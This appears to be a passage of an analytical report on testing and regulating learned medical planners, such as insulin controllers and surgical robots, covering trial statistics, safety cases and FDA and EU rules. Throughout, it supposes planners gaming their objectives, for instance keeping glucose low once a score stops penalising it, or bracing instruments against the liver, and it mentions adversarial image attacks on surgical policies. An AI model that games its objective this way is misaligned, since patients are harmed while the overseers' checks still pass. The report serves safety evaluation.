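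The score has a weakness that a planner could exploit. The part for low glucose falls to zero once glucose has been below 70 mg/dL for 15% of the time, and a reading of 69 counts the same as one of 40. Li and colleagues suggest training policies in their simulator next. If they used this score as the objective, a policy that had already reached 15% could leave the patient's glucose low for longer without reducing that part of the score any further.

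Simulating a robot may reveal what kind of harm to expect but not how often it will happen. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three trained policies in simulation and on a real robot arm handling household objects, with 30 runs in each of 12 conditions. Success rates in the two settings were strongly correlated (0.91), but rates of safety violations were not (0.09). In both settings, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer. A manufacturer should take such a finding seriously but not enter the simulated rate in a risk file as P1.

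Surgical researchers have begun similar comparisons. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tests policies on a real da Vinci research robot and in a simulator built on a trained world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. The comparison covers needle handling and knot tying, with ten trials of each task. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes an adversarial search for subtle changes to camera images that make a surgical policy move unsafely.

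Engineers who have used search-based testing tend to like it. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), all eight participants rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. But eight opinions are weak evidence, and a robot driving around boxes is much easier to simulate than one cutting tissue.

### How much a clean record proves

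Suppose a planner completes n randomly chosen trials without harming anyone. If the probability of harm in each trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

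| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row applies to the learned policy that completed appendix operations on three rabbits. With so few trials, measurements can be more informative than a count of successes. Yee and colleagues report that the policy kept instruments within 0.84 millimetres of their pivots at the entry point, and the robot would have stopped at 5 millimetres. That margin is reassuring about strain on the abdominal wall, but not about where the policy cut.

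To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without harm. If one trial causes harm, it needs about 47,000 in total. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day of insulin control takes under two seconds, so 30,000 days would take less than 17 hours. A laboratory that did ten operations a day on pig organs would need more than eight years to do 30,000.

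Those 30,000 days may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If they come from 300 virtual patients and harm depends mainly on the patient's body, the tester effectively has 300 independent trials and a bound of 1%. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tests a learned insulin controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. Even if none of the 20 were harmed, the bound would be 14%.

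Runs from a falsification search can't count towards the 30,000, because the program selects them for being dangerous. A manufacturer needs both the search, which is better at finding a flaw, and random trials, to estimate how often patients would encounter it.

### After retraining, or with different patients

Retraining produces a new policy, which has to be tested again even if the old one passed every test. A manufacturer can repeat 30,000 simulated days overnight, but it can't repeat 30,000 operations on tissue that quickly.

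A passing result is also weaker evidence if the company tested several versions to get it. A policy that harms 1 patient in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the company retrains the policy after each failed test and every new version is just as dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions passes. The company should therefore report how many versions it tested and confirm the final one on fresh trials.

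Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues also developed a version of stress testing for updates. It runs the old and new systems side by side and searches for the most likely events that lead to failure in the new one but not the old. For a retrained insulin policy, this would focus the search on what the retraining had made worse. It would miss a shortcut that both versions share, so the manufacturer would still have to test the new version by itself.

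The bound is also weaker for groups of patients who were rare in the trials. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 trials involved people with kidney disease, who clear insulin more slowly. The bound for them is based on only 300 trials and is 1%, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. A hospital that mainly treats these patients should use the 1% bound.

### Language models as hazard finders

Every test above needs a property to check, and language models might help analysts think of more properties. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (August 2026), Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues proposed a framework for medical devices in which a language model would draft hazards and controls, link each to the company's own documents, and flag weak evidence. Experts would then accept, edit or reject every item.

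The paper does not test the framework, so there is no count yet of valid proposals or missed hazards. It proposes a test on at least two devices whose safety files are not public, so that the model can't have seen the answers in training. It also reviews 90 studies of language models in safety engineering, in which recurring problems include generic or duplicate entries and missed rare hazards, which are the ones an analyst most needs help finding.

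In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four large language models for failure modes that earlier teams had not listed for software that plans radiotherapy automatically. The models produced 190. Experts rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 new ones (42%). Only three scored above the team's threshold for high risk.

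All three were about people. In the highest-scoring one, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risk plausible, though they had safeguards against it. None of the ten highest-scoring entries describes software that meets its dose goals in a harmful way, even though this software is a planner. Asking for failure modes may be part of the reason.

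The models were poor at ranking risks. Given two failure modes, they agreed with the experts about which was worse 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Nair and colleagues did not measure what the models missed, which they could have done by hiding an earlier analysis's 290 failure modes from the models and counting how many they found. The study's models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones might do better.

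Language models may be more useful for proposing properties to a falsification program than for filling in tables, because a bad table entry wastes the time of a room full of experts, while a harmless property mostly wastes computer time. If a model suggested that an instrument's shaft might press on the liver, the program could search overnight for a case where it does, provided the simulator included both.

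### Harm that nobody has named

The main objection to this testing is that a program can search only for violations of rules someone has written. If testers check only the anaesthesia pump's sedation score, the 3/n bound applies to how often the score leaves its range, not how often patients are harmed.

Broad properties such as "glucose stays in a healthy range" reduce the problem, but surgery has no single measurement like that. Experts can help by naming critical situations instead of harms. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes stress testing that uses such situations to guide the search for failures. For example, a surgeon might name times when an instrument is out of the camera's view, without predicting what the planner would do then.

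Another option is to have software flag unusual runs for a person to examine. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) tests detectors on a simulated needle-picking task with six kinds of problems, such as a slipping needle or blood over the camera. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the paper's own method flagged 118 of 120 runs with problems and raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs. With a fixed camera, it flagged only 52 of the 120.

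Those runs had visible faults, but a learned shortcut may look normal to a detector. If a planner braced its instrument against the liver throughout training, bracing would be common in the records of its behaviour, and a detector trained on those records would be unlikely to flag it. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* uses several copies of a policy and hands control to the surgeon when their predictions become too uncertain, but if all the copies had learned the same shortcut, their predictions would agree. Testers should therefore compare the planner's behaviour with that of surgeons. This would reveal the bracing, but it would also turn up many harmless differences.

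Someone still has to judge the runs that stand out. If a surgeon spent five minutes on each of the 100 strangest runs out of 30,000, the review would take about a working day. Suppose three of the 30,000 runs are harmful and each has an even chance of being among those 100. Suppose also that the surgeon recognises 83% of the bad plans shown, the rate at which doctors stopped unsafe doses in the study by Festor and colleagues. The surgeon would then have about an 80% chance of catching at least one. A tester who catches one harmful plan can write a new property and search for the others, whereas a doctor at the bedside has to catch every one.

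## What would regulators accept in place of a complete hazard list?

A manufacturer can spend months searching for harmful plans and still be unable to show that it has found them all. Carmakers have the same difficulty. ISO 21448, an international standard they have had since 2022, assumes that some dangerous situations will still be unknown when a car goes on sale.

### Known and unknown scenarios

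ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun that blinds a car's camera. For a learned insulin controller, a triggering condition might be a series of late snacks after which withholding insulin earns the best score.

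ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anybody knows about them. The table gives invented examples for the insulin controller.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The patient eats a normal dinner and enters it correctly | The patient exercises soon after a large dose |
| Unknown | The patient fasts for a day, which nobody tested but the controller handles well | Late snacks lead the controller to withhold insulin, and nobody has tested them |

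Engineers redesign the function to handle known unsafe scenarios and test it to find others. They have to argue that the remaining risk meets a target they set in advance, but they don't have to prove that no unsafe scenarios remain.

A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough estimate of how much is still unknown:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind of harm ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

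Suppose 30,000 simulated days produce 40 kinds of harmful plan, and 12 of them appear only once. The chance that the next day shows a new kind is about 12/30,000, or 1 in 2,500. If 1,000 patients used the controller for a year, we would expect about 146 days on which it did harm in a way the tests had not revealed. The estimate assumes that real days resemble simulated ones and that somebody recognised every harmful plan in the simulations.

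ISO 14971 already covers harm that occurs without a fault, so medicine doesn't need a copy of ISO 21448 for that purpose. The more useful idea to borrow from ISO 21448 is an explicit target for the risk that nobody has identified. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk but not to estimate how many hazards they have missed.

Car testing methods transfer less well to medical devices. A hundred test cars can drive a combined 800 hours a day, each with a driver ready to take over, but a surgical planner can be tested on living human tissue only by operating on a person. Carmakers can also share catalogues of road scenarios because other drivers and the weather create most of them, but many of the scenarios an insulin controller must handle result from its own actions. For example, the glucose level at midnight depends on the doses it gave at nine.

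### Safety cases

A regulator could ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer states a main claim and breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Medical regulators already accept safety cases. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends one, and suppliers of health software to the NHS in England must write a clinical safety case.

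UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety case standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles. Koopman, whose comparison of the car standards appeared earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular test. It also requires manufacturers to track indicators of whether each claim remains true after sale. If a manufacturer claims that glucose stays above 250 mg/dL for three hours on no more than 1 day in 100, and patients' records show 1 day in 20, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

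Two methods from the University of York explain how to build the argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single machine learning component. The developer takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, turns them into requirements for the model, and then justifies the data, training, tests and installation. A developer could therefore show that the anaesthesia pump's model predicts the sedation score accurately without asking whether a patient with that score might be awake.

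SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, so its users are more likely to ask that question. They describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios there, define safe operation, and argue that the design achieves it. They also have to consider what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for.

Researchers at Imperial College London and York assembled some of the evidence for such an argument in 2022, for the AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment. They defined four hazardous scenarios with the help of clinical experts. The AI Clinician recommended hazardous treatment less often than doctors in three of them and showed no clear difference in the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage these hazards and trained a safer version. This is a good example of correcting an objective,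 but the evidence covers only the four scenarios the team defined.

### An argument for an insulin controller

The main claim for a learned insulin controller might be that it is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes who would otherwise use a conventional controller. The manufacturer could support that claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
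| The safety envelope prevents dangerous glucose levels, whatever the policy plans | Analysis of the monitor and backup, with tests under sensor errors | The monitor ignores insulin that has not yet acted |
| Harmful plans inside the envelope are rare | A search for failures, then 30,000 random simulated days | The simulator excludes patients with kidney disease |
| A broken part leaves the patient on a safe treatment | FMEA and bench tests | The fixed background rate is wrong for that patient |
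| The company will notice harm that it missed | Comparison of every patient's outcome with the prediction | The outcome is the score the policy was trained on |

FMEA supports only one of the four claims. The envelope claim doesn't require a complete list of plans, but it depends on someone choosing the right quantities to limit.

A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

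### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because their writers begin with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect support for it. People who work this way tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

The best-known example is a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished a safety case for the fleet the year before. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

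Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and ensuring that operators understood them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the system is already safe. Other defenders of safety cases want writers to record and investigate possible objections to each claim, which is the purpose of the right-hand column above. They can also point out that a manufacturer writes its own risk management file under ISO 14971 and has the same reasons to be optimistic there as in a safety case.

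These replies are reasonable, but a company can easily write down objections it knows how to answer. An independent team would provide a harder test if it received the trained policy, a simulator and a budget, and earned a bonus for every harmful plan it found.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

The FDA took up several of these ideas in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026. On its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The FDA invited comments until 19 October.

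Formal policy may be a long way off. According to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance came only years after a 2021 action plan.

The paper would leave out many planners. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA defines generative AI as models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content, such as text or images. A policy that outputs an insulin dose would not normally meet that definition. ISO's 2026 machine learning specification, by contrast, excludes generative AI.

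The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is autonomy, which rises from giving information to directing somebody to act, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting alone. The second is how severe the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. According to Innolitics, the FDA's examples rate advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice about adjusting background insulin high, although both functions only give information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection is likewise rated below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

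*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid's axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because a person has less chance to catch an error as the device becomes more independent. But the probability of harm depends only partly on independence, and the grid does not include how many plans a device compares.

The word "incorrect" also needs a careful definition, because the anaesthesia pump's harmful plan is correct according to its cost formula. Reviewers would have to judge outputs by what happens to patients, or the second axis would leave out the plans that most need attention.

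### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a competency-based assessment, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes as loosely modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. A manufacturer would first test the finished device on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour. Clinical confirmation would follow, with more demanding evidence for riskier devices. The reasoning is that a device with open-ended inputs, like a doctor, can't be tested on every case it might meet.

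Exam results support broader conclusions about people than about planners. An anaesthetist who passes an exam also knows that a paralysed patient must be unconscious, even if the exam doesn't ask. A planner could earn the same marks even if nothing in its objective or model represented that fact.

For agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps, the FDA adds a separate element. Innolitics lists three abilities it would cover: planning within a safety envelope, recognising errors made by the system's tools, and stopping for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action. Of everything in the regulators' documents, this element comes closest to addressing the problem of invented plans. Assessors could test whether the device stays within its limits in situations nobody had listed, so they would not have to judge it by failure lists alone.

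Checkpoints would suit a robot that is about to cut an artery, since the cut is brief, obvious and permanent. They would work badly for insulin, because a dose can't be removed once it is given, which makes all 288 doses a day irreversible. They could also miss permanent damage from a robot bracing its instrument against the liver, since that movement may look reversible when it begins.

### What shadow deployment can show

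Clinical confirmation could come from retrospective tests on real patient data, review by clinicians or prospective studies, all of which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions. It could also come from shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working hospital but its outputs do not affect treatment.

Comparing what the anaesthesia pump recommends with the drugs actually given would be a good way to catch unsafe recommendations. An anaesthetist making the comparison would soon notice if the pump called for a lot of relaxant and hardly any sedative.

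Shadow deployment would be less good at catching a policy that gives slightly too little insulin. Suppose the conventional controller gives 0.1 units every five minutes and keeps glucose near 120 mg/dL, while the policy running in shadow recommends 5% less. Each recommendation is only 0.005 units short, which looks trivial. But if the policy were in charge and did not compensate, the patient would be 1.44 units short after a day. At 50 mg/dL per unit, that would raise glucose by about 72 mg/dL. Shadow deployment would never show this rise, because the conventional controller would still be treating the patient.

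A manufacturer could partly correct for this by feeding the policy's recommendations into a simulator that starts from each real patient's state. The result would depend on the simulator, so the manufacturer would still need a supervised trial before using the policy on patients without supervision.

### Less testing in return for more monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* already explains how the agency weighs uncertainty when deciding whether to approve a device. The National Law Review lists factors including the extent of the risks, the public health need, how practical it is to collect more evidence before sale, and whether the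 uncertainty can be resolved later. In Lenz's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade.

Innolitics argues strongly for a shift toward postmarket monitoring. A premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that no study predicted. The company adds that a study can bankrupt a small manufacturer before it sells anything. These are fair points, though Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to such manufacturers and would benefit from the shift.

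CSPI, a consumer group, argued the opposite about the draft of the earlier guidance. It objected that the FDA had justified accepting greater uncertainty by citing patients with no good treatment, but had written a policy that applied much more broadly. CSPI wanted the guidance restricted to breakthrough products. By that standard, a robot that treated strokes where no specialist was available would have a stronger case for accepting uncertainty than a learned insulin controller, because people with diabetes can already use conventional controllers.

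The trade also depends on what kind of monitoring the FDA would require. The paper suggests repeating the benchmarks periodically, watching for drift, and having clinicians review a sample of real cases. Benchmarks and drift checks would probably miss a shortcut that was present from the start, which leaves the sample. If harmful events are independent, then:

expected number of patients harmed by the time of the first detection = 1 / (share of cases reviewed × chance that the reviewer recognises the harm)

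Suppose clinicians review 1% of cases and recognise 83% of the harmful plans they see, the share that doctors recognised in the sepsis experiment by Festor and colleagues. On average, about 120 patients would be harmed by the time anyone detected the first case. That average does not depend on how often the flaw causes harm, although a rarer flaw would take longer to harm that many people. If software compared every patient's outcome with the prediction and recognised half of the harms, the number would fall to two.

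The FDA could therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty about a device if its maker checks every outcome, but should be wary of doing so if the maker checks only a sample. It could also limit early sales so that a flaw would affect fewer patients before someone found it.

### What the comments asked for

The paper drew more than 500 comments offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

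The U.S. Chamber of Commerce states the business side's case most clearly in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but not to determine a device's legal class or route to market. It wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise place similar devices differently on the grid. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing the risk.

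The Chamber would replace tests of general competence with tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform. That would make results easier to interpret and avoid implying that software has a doctor's judgement. But these tests could miss the side effects of a planner's solutions. A gallbladder robot might pass every test of grasping, clipping and cutting while pressing on the liver throughout.

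Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, because they think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong when applied to planners, because a doctor usually can't see the planner's objective or the plans it rejected. If the FDA relied on doctors to catch bad plans at checkpoints, it would be giving them a job that many providers don't think they can do.

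Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Lenz thinks that the premarket proposals fit within existing processes but that the ideas about postmarket control may require new powers.

Earlier consultations suggest that monitoring will be the hardest part to agree on. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while industry groups opposed universal requirements. The device lobby AdvaMed argues that the agency's existing powers are sufficient, and the American College of Radiology disagrees (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). If the FDA relaxed its premarket demands but could not enforce the monitoring, patients would bear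 the extra uncertainty and get nothing in return.

Lenz points out that the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though manufacturers are supposed to derive acceptance criteria from those requirements. No amount of monitoring would fill this gap. She argues that this question should come before any discussion of risk or testing. For a planner, the problem is choosing the right objective.

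### Can a company get new behaviour approved in advance?

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified changes to a device without a new FDA submission for each one. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

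These plans suit new versions of a model. A manufacturer might get permission to retrain its insulin policy every month, as long as each version kept glucose in the healthy range for at least 70% of the time on 30,000 simulated days. But a new version could reach 70% through behaviour that neither the company nor the FDA had described. The company would still have permission to sell it, and the patient's safety would depend on how well the tests covered that behaviour. Each monthly retraining would also be another chance for a bad version to pass the tests.

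UpDoc's plan avoids this problem because the app has to keep its fixed dosing rules. The manufacturer of a learned planner can't promise fixed rules, but it could fix the objective, the list of permitted commands and the safety envelope. Any change to these would need a new submission. Each retrained policy would have to pass a new search for failures, judged by an outcome that was not part of its training score. Such a plan could reasonably cover new behaviour inside the envelope, because the FDA would have reviewed the limits on what that behaviour could do.

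A device built on another company's language model could change when that company updates the model, and the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect this. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which would reveal a change in the tested behaviour but not a new shortcut in a situation the test doesn't cover.

Manufacturers may also present monitoring as a safeguard. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes how a performance monitoring plan can serve as a risk control in a premarket submission. Monitoring is a weaker control than an envelope for unanticipated solutions, because it starts to protect patients only after the device has used such a solution on one of them.

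### European law

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to planners, and the AI Act will add duties. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is both a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that device before sale. A learned insulin controller would qualify, because the Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class.

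An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties for such products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Devices already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a planner sold in early 2028 could remain exempt for years. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed, in a separate revision of device law, to stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices.

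If the duties apply, manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout the device's life, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and test against metrics they chose beforehand. The logs could help investigators reconstruct a harmful plan. But the duty to identify risks covers only known and reasonably foreseeable ones, so its application to invented plans is as open to dispute as it is under ISO 14971.

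The Act has its own version of a change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. A European assessor, like the FDA, would have to choose between approving a description of each change and approving limits that every future version must stay within.
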